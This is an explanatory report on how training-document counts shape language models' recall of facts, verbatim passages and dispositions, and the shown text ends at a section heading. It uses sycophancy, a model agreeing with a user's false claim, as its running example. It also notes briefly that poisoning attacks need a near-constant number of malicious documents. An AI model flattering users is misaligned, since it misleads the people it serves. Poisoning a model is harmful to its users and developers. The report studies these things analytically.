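# How the number of training documents affects what language models learn, from rare facts to behavioural styles

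## What is being learned and what is being counted

A large language model is a neural network that produces text piece by piece. It learns to do this from an enormous collection of documents, including web pages, books, forum threads, scientific papers and program code. These documents cover some subjects far more than others. A vast number mention France, while a minor poet may appear in only two. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023) showed in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* that a model answers a factual question more reliably when more of its training documents are relevant to the answer.

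Models learn habits as well as facts. Some agree with whatever the user asserts, some apologise a lot, and some decline requests that others accept. Researchers know much less about whether these habits depend on the number of documents that display them. The question is hard to answer partly because "learning" and "number of documents" can each mean several things.

### From raw text to an assistant

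Text reaches a model as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The basic training task is next-token prediction, in which the model assigns a probability to every token that could follow the text so far. Training then adjusts the model's parameters (its internal numbers) so that the token that did follow becomes more probable. The loss, or penalty, for a single prediction is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the true next token. The text has no labels separating statements of fact from small talk, and the model learns both fluent phrasing and knowledge of the world from the same task. This puzzle motivates *Facts in Stats* (Behnia, Deora and Thrampoulidis, 2025).

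Pretraining, the first and largest stage, repeats this exercise across a huge corpus. In *K2-Horizon* (2026), the K2 Team at the Institute of Foundation Models reports pretraining its largest model on 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics, scientific literature and multilingual data. Midtraining continued the same exercise on about 1.9 trillion tokens, which were chosen more carefully and included a larger share of long documents, reasoning, code and instruction following. Post-training, the last stage, turned the model into an assistant. The team used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a score for the outcome steers each update, and then supervised fine-tuning, which is further training on demonstrations of good answers. A base model is one that has finished pretraining but has not begun post-training.

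The boundaries between training stages are not sharp. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that midtraining has no standard definition and uses the term for any intermediate phase that is smaller than pretraining and larger than the phase that follows. The K2 Team included records of AI agents at work, in its assistant's chat format, in midtraining. Text showing an assistant behaving in a particular way can therefore appear well before post-training, so anyone counting it has to decide which stages to include.

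### A passage, a fact, a style, a disposition

A language model might learn four kinds of things from its training corpus, each of which can be illustrated with Dante. It might learn a passage, such as the opening lines of one English translation of the *Divine Comedy*. It might learn a fact, such as Dante's birthplace, Florence, an example Kandpal and colleagues also use. From thousands of reference articles, including the one on Dante, it might learn the style of an encyclopaedia entry, with dates in brackets after the name and a flat third person. It might also learn a disposition, a tendency to behave in a certain way across many situations. One example is sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. If a user insists that Dante came from Rome, a sycophantic model agrees.

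*FictionalQA* (Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues, 2025), which introduces a dataset of documents about invented events, gives working definitions for memorizing a passage, a fact and a style. Verbatim memorization means that the model perfectly reproduces some contiguous run of training tokens. The test is to give the model the first part of a passage and check whether it generates the rest. Factual memorization means that the output has the same meaning as something in the training text but completely different wording. It is tested with questions about facts that appeared in training only inside documents. Stylistic memorization means that the output differs in meaning from the training text but resembles it on the surface, for instance in formatting or in the overuse of certain words and phrases. All three can occur together, but Kirchenbauer and colleagues add that models very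 often learn a fact or a style without being able to recite any document that contained it.

Sycophancy fits none of the definitions, because a model can agree with the Rome enthusiast in any wording and about any subject. Only the relation between the situation and the response stays fixed. In *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) call a model's systematic tendency to produce particular behaviours a "propensity", and their examples include sycophancy, stereotyping and extraversion. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) uses the related idea of a persona, meaning the traits, values and style that persist across one speaker's documents. A person can write formally at work and casually to friends and still have a single persona, because the persona and the situation together predict the behaviour.

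That gives a way to distinguish style from disposition, at least in clear cases. Register, the variety of language used in a particular situation, can change while the disposition stays the same. For example, a model can flatter in legal prose or in slang. Politeness is harder to classify because it is partly a stock of phrases and partly a way of treating people. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues also count stylistic preferences as propensities. So whether a finding about style applies to a disposition depends on how much of the disposition is phrasing.

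### Three quantities behind "how often"

The natural count depends on what is being learned. For the lines of the *Comedy*, it is the duplicate count, the number of times the same sequence of tokens occurs. For Dante's birthplace, it is document frequency, the number of documents that state the fact. Kandpal and colleagues approximate this by counting the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. An exposure is one occasion in training when the model processes a statement of the fact, in any wording, so a document used twice in training supplies two exposures.

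Counting takes some care even for facts. Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025), in *LMEnt*, note that a search for "Buffalo Bills" misses documents that call the football team "the Bills" or just "the team", while a search for "Buffalo" also returns documents about the city. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore keeps one count for an entity under all its names and a separate count for each name. Sycophancy can't be counted by searching for a name, and a flattering reply rarely contains the word "flattery", so someone has to judge whether each document shows the trait.

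However one counts, mentions of named things have a long tail, meaning that a few items appear constantly and a very large number appear in only a few documents each. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) finds this pattern even among 215 countries and territories in the pretraining corpus of OLMo 2, an openly documented model. The United States and France are near the top, and most of the rest are far below. Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026), in *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, counted people, places, organisations, artworks and products across the 7.4 trillion tokens used to train OLMo 3 and found a long tail in each type.

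They also asked the models which of two entities was more popular. The 32-billion-parameter model's ranking had an average correlation of 0.795 with the corpus counts (1 would be identical order, 0 no relation), so graded judgements as well as recalled facts can follow frequency. That figure should be discounted somewhat, because the sample combined the 200 rarest and the 200 most common entities of each type, and almost any sensible ranking would separate those two groups. Among the rarest entities alone, the correlation was 0.308.

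"How often" a fact or trait appears can mean its raw count, its share (the fraction of training documents or tokens that carries it), or its variety (the number of different contexts in which it appears). Suppose a corpus of one million documents contains 100 that give Dante's birthplace. If 81 are copies of a single paragraph from a school reader and the other 19 are independent texts, the fact has 20 distinct contexts. The table shows what happens to the fact under several changes to the corpus.

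| Corpus | All documents | Documents with the fact | Share | Distinct contexts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1,000,000 | 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 20 |
| Nine million documents on other subjects added | 10,000,000 | 100 | 1 in 100,000 | 20 |
| Every original document copied ten times | 10,000,000 | 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 20 |
| Original size, with the 81 copies rewritten as different texts | 1,000,000 | 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 100 |

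The second row causes the most confusion. The corpus has grown tenfold but the number of Dante documents hasn't changed, so their share has dropped to a tenth of what it was. The effect on the model depends on how long training runs. A single pass through the larger corpus still gives 100 exposures, spaced on average 100,000 documents apart instead of 10,000. If the developer keeps the old training budget and draws one million documents at random from the ten million, the model gets about 10 exposures on average. At a fixed budget, the number of exposures rises and falls with the share, so an experiment run that way cannot be used to separate their effects.

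Spacing could matter because the model trains on other text between a fact's appearances. In their survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) explain that a fact's average contribution to each parameter update is proportional to its probability in the corpus, and that later updates from more common material often overwrite the contributions of rare facts. Over a full pass through the enlarged corpus, the fact's total contribution is roughly the same as before, but there is ten times as much unrelated text to overwrite it.

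*Hubble* (2025) presents a suite of models built to study memorization, trained on corpora of 100 billion and 500 billion tokens with planted texts. A password that occurred once was memorized better in a smaller corpus than in a larger one. Models can also forget planted text that stops appearing during training. The count alone is therefore not enough to predict whether a model will recite a string. A password is an extreme case, though, because it has no paraphrases and no connection to anything else in the corpus.

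Shares matter for vocabulary too. In *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026) trained models of up to 3.36 billion parameters from scratch on different web corpora. Nearly every word in their test questions occurred in every corpus, so presence could not explain the differences in score. The corpora differed in how much of their text went to those words, and models scored higher when their corpus matched the test vocabulary more closely. This suggests that the scores depended on how often the words appeared rather than whether they appeared at all. However, the comparisons held the token budget fixed, so they cannot separate the effect of a word's count from that of its share.

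Variety can have an effect independent of both. Behnia and colleagues built miniature corpora in which each of 100 facts appeared in a set fraction of ten sentence templates, and trained very small networks on them. Every network eventually recalled the facts in the templates where it had seen them. With very low variety, and depending on how the templates differed, some never recalled them in a new template, however long they were trained. More variety also slowed learning in the familiar templates. If anything similar holds for dispositions, a thousand near-identical flattering replies might teach a model less than a hundred set in different conversations.

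### What a model can do and what it usually does

Asking for Dante's birthplace tests an ability, namely whether the model can answer "Florence". With sycophancy, whether the model can produce it when prompted to play a fawning courtier is a separate question from how often it agrees with a mistaken user when nobody has asked it to, which is its default rate. *PropensityBench* (2025) makes the same distinction between what models can do and what they would do with dangerous tools.

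Abilities and tendencies also affect success differently. In the standard model of test-taking, more ability never lowers the chance of success. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues instead model a tendency as having an ideal range, where success is most likely. In their example, a system that likes red must pick whichever of two pots holds more money. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue pot $101, a slight liking for red is enough to cause the wrong choice, but if the blue pot holds $200, a much stronger liking does no harm. They also used prompts to push models in either direction and measured the shift, so the same trained model shows different levels of a tendency depending on the prompt.

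Why might a document count govern the ability and leave the default rate alone? The training objective suggests a reason. Izzo (2026), in *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions*, starts from a known result: for a model able to represent any function, the predictions that minimise the loss on the training data are ratios of counts. If *c* is the context so far and *x* a candidate next token,

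p(x | c) = count(c followed by x) / count(c).

Suppose a corpus contains 1,000 exchanges in which someone gets a birthplace wrong, and the reply agrees in 300 of them and corrects the error in 700. If all of these count as the same context, an ideal predictor agrees 30% of the time. Adding 9,000 more such exchanges in which the reply corrects the error lowers the rate to 3%, even though all 300 examples of agreement remain in the corpus. Adding nine million pages about gardening instead leaves the rate at 30%. The ideal default therefore depends on how common each response is among replies to the same situation, not in the corpus as a whole.

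Dante's birthplace has hardly any competition of this sort. When a text follows "Dante was born in" with a city, the city is nearly always Florence, so the ideal prediction is close to certain whether there are ten documents or ten thousand. The count still matters because a real network has limited capacity and training, and may never get near that ideal for a fact that appears only ten times.

Real networks often fall short of this ideal. Izzo compared the predictions of Pythia models (70 million to 12 billion parameters) with the exact counts in their training data. On a sample balanced by string length and frequency, about 20% of the predictions matched the count ratios almost perfectly, and many of the others were far off. The models had particular trouble with frequent contexts that have many plausible continuations. This is a concern for contested dispositions, which are in a similar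 position. His method also requires strings that occur in the corpus, and a conversation is almost always a new string. The model has to generalise from similar situations, and the formula doesn't specify which situations are similar.

*The Assistant Axis* (2026) describes next-token prediction as giving a model the ability to play different characters, and post-training as making it good at playing one of them, the Assistant. Marks and colleagues' Persona Selection Model, as *Story Imprinting* (2026) summarises it, similarly holds that pretraining teaches the model to simulate many humans, fictional characters and AIs, and that post-training selects and refines one. On that view, a developer could change the model's default character a great deal without changing any pretraining documents, but the pretraining corpus would still determine which characters were available and what else came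 with the one selected.

### Two candidate answers

The question for the rest of this report is whether dispositions depend on document counts in the way that facts do.

Behavioural traits may depend on the number of training documents in the same way facts do. The same loss trains the same parameters on everything, so a trait should grow stronger with each document that expresses it and weaken if those documents are removed. The trait would then come from a definite body of text, large or small, much as knowledge of Dante's birthplace does. Alternatively, a model may absorb dispositions from diffuse exposure, as it seems to absorb the style of an encyclopaedia. An enormous number of documents would each contribute slightly, most of them without being about the trait at all, and removing any particular thousand would make little difference. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* proposes a hypothesis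 of this kind, in which post-training shapes the assistant from fragments of many speakers' personas and the assistant inherits whatever values those fragments contain.

The two accounts predict different results if researchers delete the few thousand documents that express a trait most plainly and retrain the model. Both could also be right, one about whether a model can flatter and the other about how often it does.

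## Counting the documents behind a fact, and removing them

The evidence that a model's knowledge of a fact depends on how many training documents contain it comes largely from work by Kandpal and colleagues. For each of a large set of trivia questions, they counted the training documents that could have taught a model the answer. The text ran to hundreds of gigabytes, so they automated the count. They compared the counts with the accuracy of models trained on the same text, then retrained a model without some of the counted documents.

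### From a question to a count

The count relies on entity linking, in which software finds the names in a text and links each one to an entry in a knowledge base. "Dante" and "Dante Alighieri", for example, are linked to the same entry. Kandpal and colleagues ran an entity linker called DBpedia Spotlight over 2.1 terabytes of text, which took about three weeks on a machine with 128 processor cores. The text came from five collections, including the Pile and ROOTS, which were used to train the openly released GPT-Neo and BLOOM model families, respectively. For each entity, they stored a list of the documents that mention it.

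They ran the linker on the questions and answers too. "In what city was the poet Dante born?" gives Dante as the question entity and Florence as the answer entity. If D(x) is the set of documents that mention x, the number of relevant documents is

n = |D(Dante) ∩ D(Florence)|,

which is the number of documents on both lists. If Dante appears in documents 3, 8 and 21 and Florence appears in 8, 14 and 21, then n = 2. When a question named several entities, they used the one that shared the most documents with the answer. They discarded questions with a count of zero as probable linking errors, so their results start at one document and can't show how often a model answers correctly with none.

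A document can mention Dante and Florence without saying he was born there. A guidebook, for example, might only describe his statue. To see how often this happens, Kandpal and colleagues took 300 questions from TriviaQA, a standard trivia dataset, and read one randomly chosen relevant document for each. Of these documents, 33% contained enough information to answer the question, a further 27% contained some relevant information, and the other 40% did not help.

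This overcounting may not change the overall pattern much. If a third of the counted documents state the fact, for rare and common facts alike, the true count is always a third of the measured one, and the curve shifts sideways on a logarithmic axis. The curve would change shape if the proportion differed between rare and common facts, and a single pooled figure can't rule that out. The check also doesn't estimate how many useful documents the count missed.

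*From Data to Knowledge* (2025) uses a stricter rule, counting a fact only when both entities occur in the same sentence. This excludes a guidebook that mentions Dante and Florence in different chapters. It would also miss a biography that introduces Dante and then says "He was born in Florence."

### What the count predicts

Kandpal and colleagues gave each model four solved examples followed by a new question, with no background text, and counted an answer as correct only if it exactly matched an accepted one. The largest BLOOM model, with 176 billion parameters, correctly answered about 25% of TriviaQA questions that had around 10 relevant documents and more than 55% of those that had around 10,000. GPT-Neo models showed the same trend, as did both families on Natural Questions, a dataset built from real search queries. Model size also affected accuracy. On questions with more than 100,000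 relevant documents, the largest BLOOM model was over four times as accurate as the smallest, which has 560 million parameters.

A rise of 30 points over a thousandfold increase in documents is about 10 points for each tenfold increase. As a rough approximation over that range,

accuracy ≈ constant + 10 × log₁₀(n),

in percentage points. One more document then adds about 0.4 points when there are 10 already, and about 0.0004 points when there are 10,000. Deleting 1,000 of the 10,000 documents would cost about half a point. This is a calculation from averages over different questions, so it is only a guide to what would happen to any one fact. But it does weaken one way of telling the two accounts of dispositions apart. If researchers delete a thousand flattering documents and the model flatters as much as before, the trait might be diffuse, or it might behave just like a well-covered fact.

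Kandpal and colleagues also counted the documents that mention the question entity and, separately, those that mention the answer entity. Both counts correlated with accuracy across all questions, but neither predicted accuracy on questions whose two entities appeared together in fewer than five documents. The single-entity counts had correlated with accuracy overall because famous entities tend to appear alongside many others. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) reports a related result from inside the OLMo models. Joint counts of the subject and answer had a correlation of 0.82 with a score for how linear the model's internal link from subject to answer was, compared with 0.66 for the subject alone and 0.59 for the answer alone.

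The equivalent of a joint count for sycophancy would be the number of documents in which someone makes a mistaken claim and the reply agrees. Counting every document that contains praise would be too broad, like counting every document that mentions Florence to measure how often a single fact involving Florence appears.

Models might also do worse on rare facts because the questions about them are harder. Kandpal and colleagues tested this using Natural Questions items that five people had answered, scoring each person against the other four. Unlike the models, people were most accurate on the questions with the fewest relevant documents. They could read the relevant background text, so this shows that the rare questions were clear and answerable, not that people would know the answers from memory. When given the paragraph containing the answer, GPT-Neo models were also more accurate on questions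 with fewer relevant documents, so they had no special trouble with rare questions once they had the information.

### Deleting the documents

Common facts differ from rare ones in ways other than document count, so a correlation can't show that document count affects what a model learns. Kandpal and colleagues therefore trained a 4.8-billion-parameter baseline model on C4, a 305-gigabyte collection of English web text. They grouped TriviaQA questions by the number of relevant documents (1 to 10, 10 to 100 and so on), sampled 100 questions from each group and deleted all documents relevant to those questions, about 30% of C4. They then trained a second model on what remained.

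Both models did similarly poorly on questions that originally had few relevant documents. On questions that originally had many, the second model did much worse than the baseline. Both models answered the same questions, so question difficulty can't explain the drop. The deleted text must have contributed to the baseline model's answers.

The size of that contribution is less certain. Each model made one pass through its corpus, so the second model trained for 30% fewer steps and was slightly worse in general. To address this, Kandpal and colleagues looked only at the questions whose documents they had deleted, but a generally weaker model would do worse on those questions too. A third model trained on C4 with a random 30% removed would have separated the effect of deleting those documents from the effect of training less. The general decline was slight, so it could explain part of the large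 drop on common facts but probably not all of it.

The small difference on rare facts is also hard to interpret, because the baseline model got few of those questions right and so had little accuracy to lose. The result does not show that the few documents about a rare fact have no effect.

The experiment also compares training on all of the relevant documents with training on none of them, so it doesn't show what happens if half are deleted. The smooth curve between 10 and 10,000 documents still comes from comparing different facts. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of seeing a fact stated from the effect of general familiarity with the subject. Deleting every document that mentions both Dante and Florence removes statements of his birthplace, along with much of what the corpus contains about his life, his exile and his city.

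### Larger corpora and larger models

Kandpal and colleagues doubted that collecting more text would do much for rare facts. Increasing a corpus fivefold multiplies each count by about five, which adds around seven points by the rough formula above. The corpora they examined also had similar gaps, so adding a different source of text might not fill them. When they ranked the TriviaQA questions by document count in each of the five collections, the correlations between the rankings ran from 0.87 to 0.97. Wikipedia was the least similar to the others, and every pair without it had a correlation of at least 0.94.

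Kandpal and colleagues also considered using a larger model. They plotted the accuracy of BLOOM models on Natural Questions items with fewer than 100 relevant documents against the logarithm of model size, and a straight line fitted almost perfectly (R² = 0.98). They extended the line to estimate the size at which a model would match people or a strong system trained specifically for the task. They put this at one quadrillion parameters (10¹⁵) in their introduction, but at more than one quintillion (10¹⁸) in their section on scaling. Even the lower figure is over 5,000 times the size of the largest model they tested.

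This is better read as a description of how slowly accuracy rose with model size in 2022 than as a forecast, because the line assumes the training data and methods stay as they were for BLOOM. The human benchmark is also demanding, because the people, unlike the models, had the background text.

In the annotated corpus that Gottesman and colleagues built, about 3.2 million of the 4.3 million entities with at least one hyperlink had ten or fewer, and only about 13,000 had more than a thousand. A model could therefore do well on popular trivia and still know little about most of the entities its corpus mentions.

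### Rare facts in newer models

The relationship with document counts also appears in a newer model, OLMo-7B. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used the same kind of co-occurrence count and tested the model on 1,197 facts in twelve languages. After about 1.7 trillion tokens of training, the correlation between the log of a fact's frequency and the probability that the model recalled it was 0.93.

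Recall of individual facts was much less predictable than that suggests. For English, Liu and colleagues found that a cutoff of 108 documents best separated recalled facts from the rest. Predictions based on this cutoff were right 82% of the time, but the model recalled about 80% of the English facts, so predicting success for every fact would have done almost as well. Nearly all of the errors were the roughly 200 facts above the cutoff that the model failed to recall.

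A count can also miss documents that helped. In Catalan, the model recalled 384 facts that fell below that language's best cutoff. Liu and colleagues attribute such correct answers largely to transfer from English, where the same facts were more common. A count of the documents behind a disposition could also miss some, since the model may have learned the disposition from text in another language or genre.

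In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) asked 38 models for scholarly references and checked more than 8,900 of those references. The quality of recall followed an S-shaped curve when plotted against a combination of model size and how well the training data covered the topic. Those two quantities explained 60% of the variation across 16 models from four families, and between 74% and 94% within individual families. The better fit within families suggests that other differences between developers, perhaps in their choice of data or in post-training, also affect recall.

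*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tests how obscure a fact recent models can recall. Its 1,400 questions cover facts that a model has to store because it can't work them out by reasoning. The questions fall into seven tiers of obscurity. The easiest tier includes the capital of Norway, the fifth includes the year Eliot, Maine, was founded, and the seventh includes the country where Tadekho Hill is. Li assigned the tiers using six reference models of increasing capability. For example, the sixth tier contains questions that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro answered correctly and the one-trillion-parameter Kimi K2.5 did not. The seventh contains questions that none of the six models could answer.

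On the sixth tier, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 43.9% and its later GPT-5.5 scored 67.4%. The best models scored about 22% to 28% on the seventh, although Li notes that some of this comes from guessing and that about nine of the questions are too easy for the tier. Commercial models of 2026 can therefore answer many questions that a very large open model of the same period misses, but they still fail on most of the hardest ones.

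Across 93 models with published sizes, each tenfold increase in parameters added about 16 points to the overall score. Newer models did no better than older ones of the same size, to within the precision of the estimate. On reasoning tests, by contrast, small models have improved rapidly.

Soon after Li first circulated his paper in April 2026, *Sanity-checking Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Sturb and LawrenceC, 2026) reported serious problems with it. Sturb and LawrenceC judged 131 of the questions ambiguous or wrong, mostly in the harder tiers. They also found that the code replaced negative tier scores with zero, although the paper said otherwise. Correcting both problems cut the estimated size of GPT-5.5 from nearly 10 trillion parameters to about 1.5 trillion. Li replied that he had produced the paper with AI agents in about four days, and agreed that the method couldn't reliably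 estimate the size of closed models. His revised version, the source of the scores above, removes 89 faulty questions and the penalty for wrong answers. The finding that newer models hold no more factual knowledge than older ones of the same size held up in every check Sturb and LawrenceC ran.

Even with clean questions, the tiers show which models know a fact, not how many documents contain it. Li's evidence about frequency is indirect. For 78 of the entities he asked about, views of their English Wikipedia pages had a correlation of 0.77 with how often models answered correctly. Fame also helped with some facts more than others. For the most prominent entities, models gave the name correctly 73% of the time and the founding year 47% of the time. Texts about a famous bridge name it, but few say when it opened. Li concludes that the number of documents stating the specific fact in a usable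 form matters, though he could not measure that number directly. His conclusion agrees with the failure of the single-entity counts in 2022.

Refusals complicate the scores further, because a refusal scores zero, the same as a wrong answer, so a more cautious model appears to know less. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet declined to answer 15% of the questions in the fifth tier, while its successor, Sonnet 4, declined 85%. Badhe and colleagues likewise describe post-training as encouraging models to hedge on obscure questions. The number of documents about a fact can't account for changes in score that come from a model's willingness to answer.

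### Facts that a model has stored but does not recall

A wrong answer can mean that the model never stored the fact, or that it stored the fact but failed to produce it. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tried to tell these cases apart for 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To test storage, they gave a model the original article up to the answer and checked whether it could supply the answer, either by continuing the text or by responding to a question added at the end. They counted a fact as stored if the model succeeded in more than half of the gradable attempts at either task. To test recall, they asked four questions without the article, two in each direction, and required the model to pass all four. For example, they might ask where the band Oasis played its first show and, in the other direction, which band played its first show at that club.

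By this measure, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, yet they failed to recall between a quarter and a third of them directly. The table compares Gemini 3 Pro's results for facts from the most viewed and least viewed fifths of the Wikipedia pages. "Thinking" means the model generates intermediate reasoning before it answers.

| Gemini 3 Pro | Most viewed pages | Least viewed pages |
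|---|---|---|
| Facts stored | 99.5% | 94.5% |
| Stored facts recalled without thinking | 84.6% | 63.3% |
| Stored facts recalled with thinking | 95.9% | 83.4% |

Multiplying the first two rows gives the share of all facts that the model both stored and recalled directly, about 84% for popular pages and 60% for obscure ones. If the model had stored the obscure facts as reliably as the popular ones, that 24-point gap would have shrunk by only about 3 points. Most of the gap therefore comes from this model's difficulty in recalling obscure facts.

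Calderon and colleagues therefore suggest that the long-tail problem is more a failure to recall stored facts than a failure to store them. This may not apply to the models of 2022. Missing knowledge is still a major problem for smaller models. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the 1-billion-parameter model failed to store 85% of the facts, compared with 23% for the 27-billion-parameter model. BLOOM and GPT-Neo may well have lacked many of the rare facts that Kandpal and colleagues asked about. Kandpal and colleagues' test required an answer without any supporting text, so it could not distinguish a missing fact from one that was stored but not recalled.

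Page views are also only a stand-in for document counts, since an obscure article's contents may appear on many other websites. Wikipedia facts are fairly prominent, too. The 94.5% in the table is for facts from little-read Wikipedia pages, and a fact that appears in only two or three training documents could be much harder to store.

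## Experiments that repeat the same text and test for verbatim recall

Studies of verbatim recall can measure the effect of repetition more precisely than studies of facts can, because copies of a passage are easier to count. A program can search the corpus for the passage's exact sequence of tokens, but a fact can appear in any wording, so the number of documents that state it is always an estimate. Researchers can also plant a passage a chosen number of times and train a model on the result.

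### The prefix test

Most of these studies use some form of the prefix test, which gives a model the start of a training passage and checks whether it generates the rest exactly. A model that has memorized Longfellow's translation of Dante, for example, would follow "Midway upon the journey of our life" with "I found myself within a forest dark".

*Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) defines a string *s* as extractable with *k* tokens of context if two conditions hold. The training data must contain *s* immediately after a prefix *p* of *k* tokens, and the model must produce *s* when it is given *p* and always chooses the most probable next token. In the paper's experiments, *s* was 50 tokens long, or about 25 words.

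A model can pass this test without having memorized the passage, because some continuations are easy to guess. To find out how often this happens, Carlini and colleagues gave the same prefixes to GPT-2, which was trained on a different collection of web text. It completed about 6% of the passages, mostly number sequences, repeated tokens and common phrases. A GPT-Neo model of similar size trained on the passages completed 40%.

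A model can also fail the test on a passage it has memorized if the prompt is too short. The largest model in the study, with 6 billion parameters, completed 33% of passages when given 50 tokens of context and 65% when given 450. Any estimate of how many copies a model needs therefore depends on the length of the prompt.

### Two results from 2022

Carlini and colleagues grouped passages from the Pile by how often each occurred and tested the GPT-Neo models on them. Between 2 and 900 copies, the fraction of passages that the models could complete rose in a roughly straight line against the logarithm of the duplicate count *d*:

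fraction completed ≈ a + b × log(d).

Each doubling of the number of copies raised verbatim recall by the same number of percentage points, so going from 2 copies to 4 helped as much as going from 400 to 800. Accuracy on trivia questions followed a similar curve. The models occasionally recited passages that had only a few copies. Each tenfold increase in parameters also added about 19 points.

Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022), in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, found a much steeper relationship. They had models of 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters generate text with no prefix, then searched the output for 100-character sequences from the training data. A sequence that occurred ten times in training appeared in the output about 1,000 times as often as one that occurred once, rather than the ten times as often expected if the models had reproduced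 their corpus in exact proportion.

The two results are compatible because they come from different tests. Suppose extra copies raise the probability of each correct token in a passage from 0.90 to 0.95. In the prefix test, the model always takes the most probable token, so it completes the passage in both cases. If it instead samples tokens according to their probabilities, its chance of getting 50 in a row rises about fifteenfold, from 0.90⁵⁰ (about 0.5%) to 0.95⁵⁰ (about 7.7%). Free generation also requires the model to start the passage unprompted. The same problem would affect a study of sycophancy, where a slight change in the model's probabilities could look large or small depending on what the researcher measures.

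Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel also found that training for twice as many passes over the corpus roughly tripled the rate at which a model generated training sequences, whatever their duplicate count. If the thousandfold difference for ten times the copies reflects a steady power law, doubling the copies of a single passage would multiply its rate by about eight (2³). Both changes double the passage's exposures, but extra passes also repeat all the other text, so the passage's share of the training data stays the same. This suggests that share matters as well as count, although the eightfold figure comes from comparing different passages.

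Text that appears hundreds of times on the web, such as software licences and Bible verses, differs in many ways from text that appears once, which weakens both curves. Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel found some more direct evidence by comparing two 1.5-billion-parameter models, one trained on the C4 web corpus and the other on C4 with long exact duplicates removed. The second model reproduced about one-twentieth as much of its training text. This shows that repetition contributes to recitation, but not how much each additional copy adds.

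### Planted text in the Hubble models

The *Hubble* team, at the University of Southern California and the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems, addressed this problem in October 2025 by assigning duplicate counts at random, so popular texts were no more likely than obscure ones to get many copies. They planted each text 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times (only 0, 1, 16 or 256 for the smaller sets). Before planting the texts, they removed 7,540 matching documents from the corpus so that the counts would be accurate.

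The planted texts were of several kinds:

- 1,000-character passages from popular and little-read Project Gutenberg books, and from recent Wikipedia articles;
- one sentence from each of many pairs with the same meaning but different wording;
- biographies of invented people, and the openings of cases from the European Court of Human Rights;
- chat logs between pairs of crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online;
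- questions and answers from standard AI tests.

The eight main models covered every combination of two sizes (1 billion and 8 billion parameters) and two corpora (100 billion and 500 billion tokens), each with and without planted text. The planted copies totalled 79.9 million tokens, or 0.08% of the smaller corpus and 0.016% of the larger one.

#### Dilution

The two 8-billion-parameter models with planted text were trained on the same number of copies of each planted text, but one corpus had 100 billion tokens and the other had 500 billion. On nearly all the tests, memorization rose more slowly with the number of copies for the model trained on the larger corpus. A passage that appears 256 times in 500 billion tokens makes up the same share of the corpus as one that appears about 51 times in 100 billion.

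This experiment holds the number of exposures fixed, so it shows that the count alone does not determine verbatim recall. The passage's share of the training data fell as the gaps between copies grew, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two changes. Dilution also doesn't weaken everything a model learns from a few documents. Studies of data poisoning have found that the number of malicious documents an attacker needs stays nearly constant as the corpus grows.

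#### Model size

Larger models need fewer copies of a text to remember it. *Hubble* measured this partly through recognition, by checking whether a model assigned a lower loss to planted texts than to similar texts left out of the training data. The scores below give the probability that a randomly chosen planted text has a lower loss than a randomly chosen omitted one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Both models trained on 500 billion tokens.

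| Copies planted | Passages from little-read books, 1B model | Same passages, 8B model | Invented biographies, 1B model | Same biographies, 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.520 | 0.539 | 0.506 | 0.538 |
| 4 | 0.504 | 0.556 | 0.557 | 0.652 |
| 16 | 0.552 | 0.732 | 0.696 | 0.897 |
| 64 | 0.730 | 0.996 | 0.928 | 1.000 |
| 256 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

For the book passages, the larger model did as well with 16 copies as the smaller one with 64. The scores for a single copy are weak evidence of memory, because an 8-billion-parameter model that never saw the passages scored between 0.486 and 0.545 on the same groups by chance.

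Models also need fewer copies of a passage to recognise it than to recite it. When the team planted Wikipedia passages four times in the smaller corpus, the 8-billion-parameter model's loss on them was measurably lower, but its ability to recite them became detectable only at 16 copies. Whether four copies appear to have an effect therefore depends on whether researchers measure loss or use the prefix test.

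#### Forgetting

*Hubble* also trained six more 1-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens, inserting the texts during only part of training. When all the copies appeared in the first quarter of training, the finished model showed no sign of having memorized them. When they appeared in the last quarter, it memorized more than a model that saw the same copies spread throughout training. In checkpoints saved along the way, recall rose while the model was seeing copies, peaked when they stopped and then declined, even for texts with 256 copies.

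Text seen late in training may be easier to memorize, as well as having less time to be forgotten. In *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Huang, Yang and Potts (2024) continued training Pythia models from early, middle and late points in pretraining, with new passages inserted. After the same number of repetitions, models from later points could recite longer stretches of the passages. So a model seems to get better at memorizing as it gets better at predicting text. This may also mean that *Hubble* understates the effect of dilution, because its model trained on the larger corpus was the better of the two.

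If timing affects dispositions the way it affects recall of exact text, a document from midtraining could influence the finished model more than an identical one from early pretraining. But the Hubble timing results cover only small models and exact text. Other documents may also keep reinforcing a disposition long after the model has trained on any particular one.

### Passages that seem to need only one copy

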